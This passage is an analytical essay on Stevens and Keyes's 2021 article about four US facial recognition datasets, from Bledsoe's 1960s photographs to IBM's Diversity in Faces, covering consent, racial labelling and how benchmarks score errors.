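# Stevens and Keyes's "Seeing infrastructure": race and the history of facial recognition datasets

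## The article, its authors and its method

Facial recognition technology is software that compares images of faces to check a claimed identity or identify an unknown person. Engineers build and test it with large collections of photographs. In *Seeing infrastructure*, Stevens and Keyes (2021) trace the history of four such collections, made in the United States between 1963 and 2019. They argue that the politics of race in facial recognition is about "far more than simply representation", or how many faces of each group a dataset holds. They also question how much can be achieved by "de-biasing", which means changing data or models to make error rates or representation more equal between groups.

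Other specialists have more faith in de-biasing. The Washington think tank CSIS acknowledges in *How Does Facial Recognition Work?* that accuracy differs between demographic groups, but thinks developers can address this if they pay enough attention to training. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, quoted in *Facing Identity* (2024), wrote in 2019 that technologists could "solve" racial and gender bias through "full spectrum inclusion" in datasets, though she paired this with a pledge to prevent lethal uses of the technology.

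The journal *Cultural Studies* published the article online on 26 March 2021. It is on pages 833 to 853 of volume 35, issues 4–5, a special issue on "infrastructural politics" edited by Blake Hallinan and James N. Gilmore. Their introduction, *Infrastructural politics amidst the coils of control* (2021), lists essays on emergency dispatch, homeless encampments, police body cameras and sand, among other things. Carrigan (2018) reposted the call for papers in *Fascinating call for papers on infrastructural politics*. The call suggested Amazon's facial recognition program as a topic and asked for full drafts by 15 July 2019. Anyone can read the abstract, endnotes and author notes on the publisher's page, but not the body of the article.

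At the time of the article, Nikki Stevens was a PhD candidate at Arizona State University and a research associate at Dartmouth College, and had previously worked in software engineering. Os Keyes was a researcher at the University of Washington who studied gender, technology and power, and held one of Microsoft Research's first Ada Lovelace Fellowships for doctoral students. Keyes had also been a lawyer and a data scientist, and in 2019, according to the technology news site GeekWire, testified to the Washington State House of Representatives in support of a bill to ban government use of facial recognition. Both authors use the pronoun "they". Stevens now goes by Nikko Stevens and is an assistant professor at Smith College. Keyes has moved to the University of Massachusetts, Lowell.

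Keyes, at least, came to the subject with a firm position. In an earlier essay, according to a summary on the page for Real Life's *Condition Critical*, they argued that reform-based approaches only "make violent systems more efficiently violent". In the milder 2021 abstract, Stevens and Keyes raise questions about the "side-effects and limitations" of de-biasing, which leaves room for it to do some good.

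### How a facial recognition system uses photographs

A facial recognition search compares a new image, called the probe, with a gallery of stored photographs of people whom the operator can already name. The probe might be a frame from a shop's camera, and the gallery might hold driving licence pictures or mugshots. In *Facial Recognition Technologies*, Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020) divide the process into capture and detection, enrolment (adding a person to the gallery), digital representation, comparison and a matching decision.

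In the representation step, the software computes a list of numbers from the pixels of each face. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) calls this list a template. The software then compares the templates, rather than laying one picture over another, and gives each comparison a similarity score. Many systems return a ranked list of the candidates whose scores pass a set threshold.

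Whoever chooses that threshold has to trade one kind of error against another. A lower threshold produces more false positives, in which the system wrongly matches photographs of two different people, while a higher one misses more true matches. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distributes face datasets and tests commercial systems. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) writes the false positive identification rate as FPIR(N, T), where N is the number of people in the gallery and T is the threshold, and the false negative rate as FNIR(N, R, T), where R is the number of candidates that someone examines. NIST calls the case T = 0 "investigation", in which the system returns its best candidates however low their scores and a person reviews them. It calls the use of any higher threshold "identification".

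An example with figures shows why N belongs in the formula. In NIST's one-to-one test, where a system only checks a claimed identity, the default false match rate is one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The largest gallery in NIST's one-to-many test holds 12 million identities, according to the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026). If a search of that gallery behaved like 12 million separate comparisons at the one-to-one rate, it would return 12,000,000 × 0.000001 = 12 false matches on average. This is not a measured error rate, and operators can set a stricter threshold for large searches. But a system that rarely errs at a passport gate can still match the wrong people when the police search a whole state's licence photographs.

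The gallery and probe belong to a system in use. Before a system reaches that stage, developers need a training set and a test set. The software learns from the training set as an algorithm adjusts its internal settings until two photographs of the same person yield similar lists of numbers and photographs of different people do not. The test set is a separate collection used to measure the software's errors. A benchmark is a test set and a fixed scoring procedure that many developers share.

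The training set and the test set both affect the finished system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* names biased training data as one source of unequal errors. The test set has a less visible effect, through what developers count as success. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, the best models now reach 99.95 per cent on standardised evaluations but do appreciably worse in real settings. Developers who optimise for a benchmark are fitting their systems to the conditions of its photographs, whatever those are.

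### Why a dataset can count as infrastructure

*Scaffolding, Hard and Soft* dates the word "infrastructure" to the mid-1920s, when it at first meant heavy physical works. By 1997 a US presidential commission was also applying it to banking, government services and information systems.

In the 1990s, researchers in science and technology studies, the field that examines how society shapes science and technology, broadened the meaning of "infrastructure" further. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star urged researchers to "study boring things", such as technical specifications and lists of numbers, because people stop noticing the systems they depend on and the decisions built into them. Star and Karen Ruhleder described several traits of infrastructure. It incorporates standards, it builds on earlier systems, newcomers learn it as they join a profession, and its users mostly notice it when it breaks.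 Star also insisted that whether something counts as infrastructure depends on the person. For example, a staircase is infrastructure to most people in a building but an obstacle to someone in a wheelchair.

A shared collection of faces fits this description well. NIST has run more than 350 algorithms through its one-to-one test, using photographs that the algorithms' developers did not choose. The photographs often came from existing files of visa applicants or arrestees, and they keep the poses and lighting that suited those files. Developers can work for years without thinking about any of this, though someone the police arrest on a false match has more reason to.

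In their call for papers, Hallinan and Gilmore also wrote that infrastructure "always has a politics", because it shapes who holds authority over whom. They cite the political theorist Langdon Winner for this point.

Stevens and Keyes use the term "infrastructural assemblage" in their abstract, and on the article's opening page they call facial recognition "an umbrella term for a set of technologies", a line that Taylor (2024) quotes in *FRT in ‘Bloom’*. An assemblage, a concept from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, is a working arrangement of unlike parts, technical and social, with no single designer or centre. The word allows for parts that arrived at different times and for different reasons, whereas "infrastructure" alone might suggest something planned and built all at once. For example, a police force can replace its matching algorithm every year while keeping its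 mugshot archive, camera contract and booking routine.

Taylor offers an example from statistics. In 1936 the Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, who was interested in racial classification, devised a measure of how far apart two sets of measurements lie:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y))

Here x and y are the two lists of measurements, and S records how much each measurement varies in the population and how the measurements vary together. A difference in a measurement counts for less if that measurement varies widely among people. Engineers used this measure in earlier facial recognition systems, and they didn't need to know what Mahalanobis had wanted it for. Current systems mostly compare templates by simpler distances, so Taylor overstates the measure's place in them by finding it throughout modern facial recognition.

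An assemblage could include anything, such as cables, passport rules or the Cold War, and an explanation that includes everything does not explain much. Stevens and Keyes limit this problem by following one component, the dataset.

Their other main term is racialisation, the process by which people and institutions sort others into races and treat them accordingly. On this view, race is a product of the sorting, not a natural fact visible in a face. Stevens and Keyes note in the article's third endnote that information attached to a photograph may come from someone other than the person in it, including a third party's assessment of that person's identity. For example, a booking officer might record someone's race at a glance, and years later an engineer might treat that judgement as correct when calculating error rates by race. A team that wants to balance a dataset has the same problem,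 because it must first decide each person's race. *Facing Identity* draws on the cultural scholar Claudio Celis Bueno to make the related point that the face itself is "the product of a specific social assemblage" and not a natural given.

The labels still have a use. Without sorting people into groups, however crudely, nobody could have shown that facial recognition software fails some groups more often than others, and critics of the technology rely on those findings too.

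### The documents and the four cases

Stevens and Keyes worked from a corpus of documents about facial recognition. They cite each as "DFR" plus an index number, because the author and year are often hard to find. The project was under way by March 2019, when they and Jacqueline Wernimont wrote about NIST's test data in Slate. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* described the evidence at that stage as a mix of public documents and material from freedom of information requests.

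In their first endnote, Stevens and Keyes promise to put the full corpus online "at the culmination of our research project". The promise begins "Note to reviewers", which was evidently left in by mistake. They do not seem to have published the corpus, as neither Stevens's home page nor Keyes's mentioned a public version in 2026. This is a weakness in a work of document history, because outsiders cannot compare the four datasets with the ones Stevens and Keyes read about and set aside.

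The four cases are the photographs that the computer scientist W. W. Bledsoe used in the 1960s, the US Army's FERET collection of the 1990s, the MEDS collections of 2009 and 2011, which contain mugshots of dead arrestees, and IBM's Diversity in Faces of 2019. Stevens and Keyes call them "exemplary", which is fair given how much they differ in date and sponsor. Four cases are enough to show that a dataset can raise racial questions that a count of the people in it would miss, but not how common such questions are in other face datasets.

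Stevens and Keyes also treat a dataset's technical manual as evidence of what its makers thought worth recording, what they left out, and whom they expected to read it. In endnote 13 they write that such a manual is "not a neutral reporting of the contours of a technical object" but itself an object that people made under particular social conditions. Keyes had already tried this approach in *The Gardener’s Vision of Data*, an essay published in Real Life in spring 2019. The MEDS manual includes a photograph of a man in distress, which is captioned as an example of software output "requiring manual editing". Keyes asks how researchers reached the point of seeing only that. The question is a good one, though a caption in a manual is weak evidence of what its writers felt. They may have been troubled by the picture and thought a manual was the wrong place to mention it.

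Stevens and Keyes do not print the mugshots. In endnote 12 they say they are "unwilling to reproduce the nonconsensual sharing of people's images", but they give the address of the NIST page for downloading them. This keeps the faces out of the journal but lets other researchers check the source. NIST now directs anyone who wants the files to a dataset request site.

### What a ban leaves in place

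In *The Bones We Leave Behind*, an essay in Real Life, Keyes worked out what the infrastructural view means for policy. The essay is undated, but Keyes refers to recent bans on police use of facial recognition in Oakland, San Francisco and Somerville, Massachusetts, and to a Californian bill on body cameras that was still under consideration. *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (2019) cites a news report of the Oakland ban from 17 July 2019, so Keyes was writing in the second half of that year, not long after drafts for the special issue were due.

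Keyes supports the bans but worries about what they leave in place. A city that adopts facial recognition often has to install high-definition cameras and central storage too. Keyes notes that San Francisco's ordinance prohibits the recognition software outright but is much more lenient about the camera networks and databases that feed it. After the ban, officers can still watch the footage themselves, as Keyes says they do around the clock in Atlanta. If a later council lifts the ban, the police could run the software over old recordings and trace people's movements on days when the ban was in force. Keyes uses Bonnie Sheehey's phrase "temporal governmentality" for the result, which is that people have to behave as if the software were in use now, because it may one day be run on today's footage. Keyes wants cities to take down the cameras and unplug the servers.

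Later events support the general worry about reuse. The Nation (2025) reports that in 2025 a US police department considered giving a technology company more than 2 million mugshots, which officers had taken to book people, in return for free use of its facial recognition program.

The remedy is harder to defend than the diagnosis because cameras and servers have other uses, some of which residents may want. Keyes also does not consider a middle course. A rule requiring the city to delete footage after a few weeks would prevent most searches of past footage without removing any cameras. A future council could repeal that rule too, but it could not recover footage the city had already deleted.

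Keyes also gives a weak explanation of why the technology improved. They credit sharper cameras and three-dimensional modelling for a rise in accuracy from 85 per cent outside controlled conditions, around 2010, to at least 98 per cent in 2018. The first figure appears to be 100 minus a false-positive rate of 15 per cent, which ignores missed matches. More importantly, the largest gains of that decade came from deep neural networks, which learn from very large sets of labelled photographs. This correction weakens the essay somewhat and strengthens the 2021 article, because it shifts attention from cameras to training data. A city council can order cameras removed but has no comparable way to withdraw photographs from a model that a company has already trained on them.

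## From Bledsoe's photographs to the FERET benchmark, 1963 to 2003

### Mugshots, measurements and film

The usual pose in face datasets dates back to the nineteenth-century police mugshot. Police needed to recognise repeat offenders who gave new names. In 1879 Alphonse Bertillon, a clerk with the Paris police, devised a system in which officers measured parts of the body, such as the head and the left foot, and filed each person's card by the measurements. He also standardised the mugshot, with one view from the front and one in profile. Taylor traces the spread of this format from police stations to passports and driving licences.

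Taylor credits the system jointly to Bertillon and Cesare Lombroso, which blurs a useful distinction. Lombroso was an Italian physician who thought criminals were a distinct physical type. Bertillon used measurements to tell one individual from another, which requires no theory of types. Facial recognition software has the same aim as Bertillon's system, and it also reduces a person to a list of numbers.

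Stevens and Keyes mention Kodak's "Shirley cards" in their endnotes. Kodak supplied these reference pictures of a white woman to photographic laboratories, where technicians adjusted their printing equipment until her skin looked right. Darker skin often came out badly at the same settings. The link to face datasets is less direct. The FERET photographers of the 1990s used Kodak colour film, which Kodak processed, but the team then converted the pictures to greyscale. The conversion removed any colour cast but could not restore detail that the film had failed to record in dark skin, so some of the old bias may have survived, though this has not been established.

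### Whose photographs Bledsoe used

Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe was a mathematician who left the weapons laboratory Sandia in 1960 to co-found Panoramic Research in Palo Alto, California. Most of the firm's income came from contracts with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. In January 1963 Bledsoe proposed a study of whether a machine could identify people from sharp photographs taken at a single angle. The proposal is in his *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (1963), which he addressed to a client called the King-Hurley Research Group. Justine Lange, who tracked down the reports and put them online, identifies King-Hurley as a front for the CIA, citing a 1978 Washington Post article and a 1979 book. In 2014 the CIA declined to confirm or deny having any such records.

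The date Stevens and Keyes give for Bledsoe's dataset, 1963, is the year of the proposal. The photographs that the visual culture scholar Lila Lee-Morrison reproduces in *Portraits of Automated Facial Recognition* come from a 1964 report. They all show white men of various ages, and she writes that nobody knows where Bledsoe got them. Lange guesses from who is in the pictures that they came from a criminal database.

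Taylor is much more definite, and writes that Bledsoe used 2,000 police mugshots. The other evidence doesn't support this. Bledsoe's colleagues described his work in the University of Texas' *In Memoriam Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe*, and *Woody Bledsoe* (Ballantyne, Boyer and Hines, 1996) gave much the same account in AI Magazine. These accounts use the phrase "a book of mug shots", but as a comparison to explain the task of searching a large file for one face. Their figure of over 2,000 photographs comes from later experiments at the Stanford Research Institute. Taylor also cites a much later NIST mugshot collection in the same passage, and may have confused it with Bledsoe's photographs.

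According to Taylor, New York State later recruited Bledsoe to adapt his method for a criminal justice information system and solve "the mug-file problem". This later link to the police leaves unknown where the 1964 photographs came from.

### How the matching worked

Bledsoe first explained why a computer could not recognize a face by laying one photograph over another. Lee-Morrison describes two double exposures from Bledsoe's report. In one, he superimposed photographs of two different men in the same pose and light, and the faces merged almost perfectly. In the other, he superimposed two photographs of the same man with his head turned differently, which produced a jumble of ears, eyes and hair. A point-by-point comparison would therefore have matched the two different men.

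Bledsoe worked with Helen Chan and Charles Bisson on a different method in 1964 and 1965. It had five steps:

1. An operator placed a photograph on a RAND tablet, an early drawing tablet, and marked features such as the centres of the pupils, the corners of the eyes and the point of the hairline.
2. The computer used the coordinates to calculate 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth and the gap between the pupils. (Taylor gives 22 measurements.)
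3. The program estimated how far the head was turned, tilted or leaning, and recalculated the distances as if the person had faced the camera.
4. For a known person, the computer stored the corrected distances with the person's name.
5. For an unknown person, it compared the distances with every stored record and returned the closest ones.

Operators could process about 40 pictures an hour, so a file of 2,000 photographs would take about 50 hours to prepare. Bledsoe accurately called the system "man-machine", since a person examined every photograph.

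The computer's task was to return as short a list as possible that still included the right person. In the later Stanford tests, according to Bledsoe's colleagues, it consistently did better than people at the same task. Nautilus' *The Bias in the Machine* describes an experiment in which stored measurements cut the number of pictures a person had to look through by 99 per cent.

### What one standard head assumes

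The third step is where Bledsoe needed a "standard head". When a head turns, its features shift sideways by amounts that depend on how far forward they sit. For a distant camera, a point at sideways position x and depth z appears, after the head turns through an angle φ, at

x′ = x cos φ + z sin φ

A photograph gives x′ but not the depth, z, which the program needs to recover x. The people in the pictures were not available to measure, so Bledsoe took the depth from a model based on measurements of seven heads.

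Suppose, using invented figures, that the tip of the nose is 40 millimetres in front of the pupils on the standard head but only 34 on a particular person. If that person turns by 30 degrees, the correction misplaces the nose by (40 − 34) × tan 30°, or about 3.5 millimetres, which is roughly a tenth of the sideways distance from the nose to a pupil. The program would make the same error on two photographs with the same pose, so the error would largely cancel, but Bledsoe wanted to match photographs with different poses.

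*The Standard Head* (2018), a conference abstract in the history of science, connects this model with the "racial norms" of early facial recognition. That case is partly convincing, because the program treated one set of proportions as the starting point for every face, and Bledsoe's colleagues did not record whose seven heads those proportions came from. How much harm this did is unclear. The correction would also have worked badly for a white man with an unusually flat or long face, and photographs of white men alone could not show whether it worked worse for other groups.

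Using more varied heads would have helped only partly, because the standard head would still have been an average. Bledsoe could have made a separate standard head for each race, but an operator would then have had to assign everyone in the file a race first, as anyone balancing a dataset must. Each head would also still have averaged over differences within a race. This is a good early example for Stevens and Keyes because the obvious ways to make the model more representative either leave the problem in place or require more racial sorting.

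A later project for the Houston police explicitly made a similar assumption. Rhodes and Prasertchuang (1977), in *Forgery Application of a Pattern Recognition Algorithm for Facial Images*, assumed a "proportional standard face" whose nose was about as wide as the gap between the inner corners of the eyes. Nose width varies between people and, on average, between populations. They tested the correction on a mannequin, with an average error of 1.19 per cent, and on one white man, with an average of 2.90 per cent. They found that the correction made little difference to their matching algorithm in most cases and left it out of their field trial. It is fair to criticise the narrow testing, but the correction probably did little damage in Houston.

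Bledsoe also considered sorting faces by race. One of four approaches in his 1964 report was to have the machine narrow the field through a series of simple decisions, first whether the person was male or female, and then whether the person was "Oriental or not". He suggested this to save computation, and there is no sign that his team built it. Still, the idea of race as a convenient way to sort faces was there from the beginning, even though the project's photographs showed only white men. According to Lee-Morrison, Bledsoe also cited both Bertillon and Lombroso, though citing Lombroso does not make him a follower.

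By the early 1990s, researchers were replacing hand-marked distances with methods that used the whole image. The best known was eigenfaces, which Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland at MIT developed with the television ratings company Arbitron to detect who in a household was watching. The program starts from the average of a set of training photographs and then finds the patterns in which those photographs most differ from the average. It describes a new face as

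face ≈ average + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is one of the patterns and each w is the amount of that pattern in the face. Matching then means comparing lists of w. The average and the patterns both come from the training photographs, so a face unlike those photographs gets a poorer description. Seven heads no longer set the norm, but the choice of photographs did.

### Who paid for FERET, and who sat for it

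The Face Recognition Technology programme, or FERET, began in September 1993. The Defense Department's Counterdrug Technology Development Program funded it through the military research agency DARPA, and the Army Research Laboratory managed the technical work. Phillips, Rauss and Der (1996) wrote in *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* that the aim was to assist "security, intelligence, and law enforcement personnel". They concentrated on an electronic mug book, which would show an officer the 20 closest matches to a surveillance photograph, and on picking out a few wanted people from a crowd, for example at an airport or border crossing. They also listed civilian uses, including checks for people making multiple welfare claims.

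Tucker (2022), in *Mr Interdiction, the 1980s War on Drugs, and Building Future Infrastructure*, argues that the War on Drugs replaced the Cold War as the main justification for improving facial recognition. The sponsor's name is strong evidence that drug enforcement funded the work, but weaker evidence that it shaped the design. The counterdrug budget seems to have paid for a general-purpose tool. Phillips and colleagues mention smugglers, but alongside terrorists and "other criminals", and most of their proposed uses have no particular connection with drugs.

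Harry Wechsler of George Mason University in Virginia directed the photography under contract to the Army. One assistant briefed each volunteer and obtained a signed release form, and another told the person which way to face. The volunteer sat before a plain roll of paper, took off any glasses, and posed for at least five pictures, including two from the front with different expressions. Most sets also had views from the side and from angles in between. Although the sitters were volunteers, the plain background and the front and side views resembled those in Bertillon's police photographs.

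The artist Trevor Paglen, who made a series of prints from the collection, gives a different account of the sitters. In Paglen Studio's *It Began as a Military Experiment* (2017), he describes tens of thousands of pictures of many thousands of people, most of them staff at a Maryland military base. The finished collection was much smaller, with 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Phillips and colleagues, writing at the time, place most of the early sessions at George Mason and several at Army Research Laboratory sites. Some sitters may well have been laboratory staff, but it seems doubtful that most were.

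Stevens and Keyes date FERET to 1995 in their abstract. That is a reasonable date for the major test held in March of that year, but the FERET team took photographs from August 1993 until 1996. By the time of the test, it had 8,525 images of 884 people, about 60 per cent of the final number of images.

FERET handled consent better than many later datasets, including MEDS, which contains mugshots of dead arrestees. The release forms were a legal precaution, and concern about people's rights to their own images also led the Army to limit distribution at first to researchers in the United States. Each file name included a code for whether the picture could appear in a publication. But someone who signed a form in 1993 could hardly have foreseen that more than 460 research groups would use the dataset, or that DARPA would release a sharper version in colour in 2003.

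The file names also contain no code for race, although they have codes for pose, date, film speed, glasses and a change in hair length. In the 1990s, a developer who had only the pictures and their file names had no labels from which to calculate error rates by race. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge questions about "the age, racial, and sexual distribution of the database", but reply that the priority at that stage was performance on a large number of people. The colour version of 2003 has labels for race, sex and year of birth.

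### How the tests kept score

FERET's main contribution was a common test. Before it, according to Phillips and colleagues, nobody could accurately compare the algorithms in the research literature. Most research groups had photographed fewer than 50 people, each under conditions that suited its own work. Pentland's group had about 7,500 images, but the lighting was controlled and the eyes were always in the same place. An algorithm that scored 95 per cent on one group's pictures was not necessarily better than one that scored 85 per cent on another's.

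The Army gave developers some of the FERET photographs and kept the rest for testing. In August 1994 officials visited each of five research teams with one tape of gallery images and another of probes. They replaced the file names with random numbers so that no program could match images by name, watched the tests run, and took the results and both tapes away. The main test had a gallery of 317 people and 770 probes. In March 1995 the gallery grew to 831 people.

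For each probe, the algorithm ranked the gallery from most to least similar. The main score was the rank-k identification rate:

rank-k rate = probes whose true match is among the top k results ÷ all probes

"All probes" here means only probes with a true match in the gallery, since the others could never count as correct. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, 43 of 50 probes had their true match in the top 10, so the rank-10 rate was 43 ÷ 50 = 86 per cent. Raising k never lowers the score. In the 1994 test, the MIT algorithm ranked the right person first for 80 per cent of probes and in the top 10 for about 87 per cent.

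This suits a mug book, where an officer looks through the list and makes the decision. But a search counts as a success at k = 10 even if nine other people rank above the right one. The score also doesn't cover searches for people who are not in the gallery, where every face on the list is wrong. FERET tested for these false alarms separately, with a gallery of only 25 people and 305 probes.

A single overall rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that a test has 1,000 probes, all with a true match in the gallery. An algorithm correctly identifies 95 per cent of the 800 probes from one group and 70 per cent of the 200 from another:

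(800 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.70) ÷ 1,000 = (760 + 140) ÷ 1,000 = 90 per cent

The published score is 90 per cent, although the algorithm fails six times as often on the smaller group. If that group supplied only 100 of the 1,000 probes, the same software would score 92.5 per cent. If each group supplied 500, it would score 82.5 per cent. Balancing the test set changes how much each group counts towards the total, but the gap is visible only when each group is scored separately.

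Phillips and colleagues on the FERET team reported separate results for turned heads, pictures taken on different days, and images they had digitally darkened or shrunk. They also reversed the contrast of some people's clothes to check whether algorithms were recognising the clothes instead of the face. They could have reported results by race too if they had recorded it. A shortage of people from a particular group would not have been a sufficient reason to leave that group out, because some of the categories they did report were small, with 60 repeat sittings and 26 quarter-turned heads among the probes in 1994.

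### From FERET to the vendor tests

By 2000, companies were selling dozens of facial recognition systems, and government agencies kept asking which ones worked. In response, the DoD Counterdrug Technology Development Program Office, FERET's original sponsor, organised the Facial Recognition Vendor Test 2000, with DARPA and the National Institute of Justice as co-sponsors. Companies applied to the counterdrug office to take part. P. Jonathon Phillips, the lead author on FERET, helped write the results. The vendor tests later became a NIST programme. Tucker describes FERET as essential to them, and the continuity of funding, people and method supports this.

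The next test, in 2002, kept the mug-book format but on a new scale. Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) reported that systems had to return the 10, 20 or 25 known faces most similar to a new one. The test used 121,000 images, and Phillips put the number of comparisons at 15 billion, about what comparing every image with every other would require. A test that large can detect rare errors that FERET's few hundred probes would have missed.

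It also needed far more faces than a university photographer could collect, so the organisers took them from a government file of visa applicants from Mexico. These people had handed over their photographs to get a visa, whereas Wechsler's volunteers had come to be photographed for the dataset and had signed a form. Counting faces by ethnicity would show a gain in representation but not this difference in how the photographs were obtained.

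## Mugshots of the dead and IBM's Diversity in Faces, 2009 to 2020

### How MITRE turned arrest records into test data

The Multiple Encounter Dataset, or MEDS, consists of police photographs of people who had died by the time of its release. The FBI supplied the files, and MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government, prepared them in an FBI laboratory for NIST to distribute. *NIST Special Database 32 Multiple Encounter Dataset I (MEDS-I)* (Curry, Founds and colleagues, 2009) describes the first part, and *NIST Special Database 32 Multiple Encounter Dataset II (MEDS-II)* (Founds, Orlans and colleagues, 2011) describes the second.

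Each file came from one "encounter" with a person, usually an arrest. MITRE extracted the pictures of faces, discarded those of scars and tattoos, and corrected errors in the date, sex and race fields. Founds and colleagues thought some errors might come from people who "may not have cooperated with the process".

Curry and colleagues kept each person's date of birth, sex, race, weight, eye colour and hair colour. For privacy, they removed names and the circumstances of arrests, and painted over a name on a mechanic's shirt. This protects people only partly, because anyone who knew them could still recognise their faces. Some of the people pictured have bruises, or bandages "presumably from recent injury". Curry and colleagues mention that these injuries can be hard to interpret without a "clean" picture for comparison.

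Together, the two parts contain 1,309 images of 518 people. The people added in MEDS-II had nearly four encounters each on average, but 248 of the 380 people in MEDS-I had only one, despite the dataset's name. Testing whether software can match pictures of the same person requires at least two pictures of that person. Someone with n front-facing pictures provides n(n − 1)/2 pairs that software should match, so two pictures give one pair and 18 pictures give 153. Based on figures in the MEDS-II manual, 27 people with eight or more pictures account for 1,292 of the 2,208 pairs. A developer who measured missed matches on all the pairs would be testing mainly on the 5 per cent of people whom the police had photographed most often.

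Founds and colleagues write that the race label in each record came either from the person or from someone else's observation, but the list of fields in MEDS-I has one entry for race and none for who assigned it. They also write that race "ultimately is a social or cultural interpretation", which is close to Stevens and Keyes's own view, but they still used the labels to compare how software performed on different groups.

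The FBI wanted the data to improve tools for Next Generation Identification, its biometric identification system, and for forensic comparison and training. NIST released MEDS for a 2010 evaluation of biometric systems, but also offered it to "any user interested in biometric research". NIST later printed some of the pictures as examples in a report.

Neither manual explains why the FBI chose dead people. One likely reason is that US rules on research with human subjects apply only to the living. FERET's volunteers had signed release forms, but nobody could ask the people in MEDS for consent, and neither manual mentions asking their families.

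### Errors on Black faces

MITRE also tried out software on the pictures, including Stasm, which marks 68 points on a face, such as the corners of the eyes and the line of the jaw. Staff accepted Stasm's output for nearly 80 per cent of the pictures it processed and corrected most of the rest by hand. They corrected a higher share of the pictures of Black people, which Founds and colleagues attributed to low contrast between chin and neck.

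They then used a recognition program, PittPatt, to compare everyone in the set with everyone else at a strict threshold. It produced 12 false matches involving only five people, all African American men. That is too few to measure a difference between groups. The number of Black men in the set may also partly explain the result, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of a group's size. Doubling a group from 50 to 100 people raises the number of pairs from 1,225 to 4,950. If software mostly confuses people within the same group, the larger group will have about four times as many false matches, even when the software is equally accurate on every pair.

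### The Slate article and NIST's reply

In March 2019 Stevens, Keyes and Jacqueline Wernimont, a digital humanities scholar at Dartmouth, wrote about MEDS for a general audience in Slate. In their opening, quoted in beSpacific's *Government Is Using Most Vulnerable People to Test Facial Recognition Software*, they accuse the US government, researchers and companies of testing facial recognition on "immigrants, abused children, and dead people" without consent. They call NIST "perhaps the worst offender".

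Stevens and Keyes found that, besides MEDS, NIST's vendor tests used pictures of sexually exploited children, visa applicants (especially from Mexico), air travellers, and people booked on suspicion of a crime. NIST's own publications support much of this. NIST (2019) lists a "child exploitation database" and a mugshot database among its test sets. NIST told Scientific American in an interview that one study used more than 18 million images of over eight million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

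According to Biometric Update, the article reports that 47.5 per cent of the photographs in MEDS are of Black people, who make up 12.6 per cent of the US population. Founds and colleagues show the racial breakdown in a chart but give no percentages in the text of their manual, so the exact figure cannot be confirmed from the text. Tucker and Ramnarine (2020), in *Datasets of Criminal Faces Within and Under Facial Recognition Software (FRS)*, trained an image generator on MEDS and found that most of the faces it produced looked like African American men. This is consistent with a large share of Black people in the dataset, although image generators can exaggerate whatever is most common in their training data.

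The figure also compares a share of photographs with a share of people. One person appears at least 18 times in MEDS, so the Black share of the 518 people could be higher or lower than 47.5 per cent, though probably not low enough to close a gap of nearly four to one.

Jennifer Huergo, a NIST spokesperson, replied that other agencies had collected the data for their own missions, and that NIST used it in line with human subject protection reviews. She said the Department of Homeland Security had kept the child exploitation images and never transferred them to NIST.

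In the MetaFilter thread *Well this is Bleeping Creepy* (2019), readers made some fair objections to this part of the article. One pointed out that the programme's purpose was to identify abused children, and that the test ran offline, so the images did not go to the software companies. NIST's plan for the 2016 test included grouping pictures by person when the number of people was unknown, which would help an investigator with a large unsorted collection. Investigators collected these images to find victims and offenders, and the test served the same purpose. MEDS is a stronger example for Stevens, Keyes and Wernimont, because NIST gave copies to outsiders for any kind of biometric research.

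They called for more regulation rather than more diverse datasets. They wanted ethicists and advocates for immigrants, children and other marginalised groups to write the policies, and thought NIST was unfit to. They wrongly described NIST as the industry's regulator. It measures systems and develops standards but cannot order a company to change anything. They were right, though, that a human subject review does not decide whether the police should have better facial recognition.

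### A million faces from Flickr

IBM responded to bias in facial recognition with data. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) counted the faces in well-known datasets and found that most of the datasets were heavily skewed. For example, 81 per cent of the faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used benchmark, were lighter-skinned, and 77 per cent were male. Software had reached 99.8 per cent accuracy on that benchmark.

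Merler and colleagues built their own dataset from a collection of 100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They kept only colour pictures with a Creative Commons licence, which permits reuse on certain conditions. Software then found the faces and discarded those that were small, blurred or turned away from the camera. About 970,000 remained. Despite its name, Diversity in Faces was more a tool for measuring variety than a balanced collection. Merler and colleagues did not select for skin colour, age or gender, and they warned that the set would reflect any skew among Flickr's users.

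They described each face with 47 numbers in ten groups, mostly calculated by software. These included 28 facial proportions, such as the width of the nose divided by its height, and measures of symmetry and contrast. The dataset had no label for race, but a neural network estimated age and gender, and three online workers also labelled each face as male or female and gave an age.

For skin colour they used the individual typology angle:

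ITA = arctan((L − 50) ÷ b) × 180 ÷ π

Here L is the lightness of a patch of skin in the picture and b is its yellowness. With this method, no one has to judge a person's colour by eye, but the angle depends on the photograph as well as the skin. If b is 15 and L is 60, the angle is about 34 degrees. If dimmer light lowers L to 50, the angle for the same person drops to 0.

### What IBM meant by diversity

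Stevens and Keyes write in endnote 14 that IBM "does not offer their definition of diversity", and assume that it meant race, gender and age. This is not quite right. Heynen (2020), in *Biometric Aesthetics*, quotes IBM's first announcement, which promised images "equally distributed across skin tones, genders, and ages". Merler and colleagues also borrowed formulas that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat. One of them is the Shannon index, with a matching score for evenness:

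H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₛ ln pₛ)

E = H ÷ ln S

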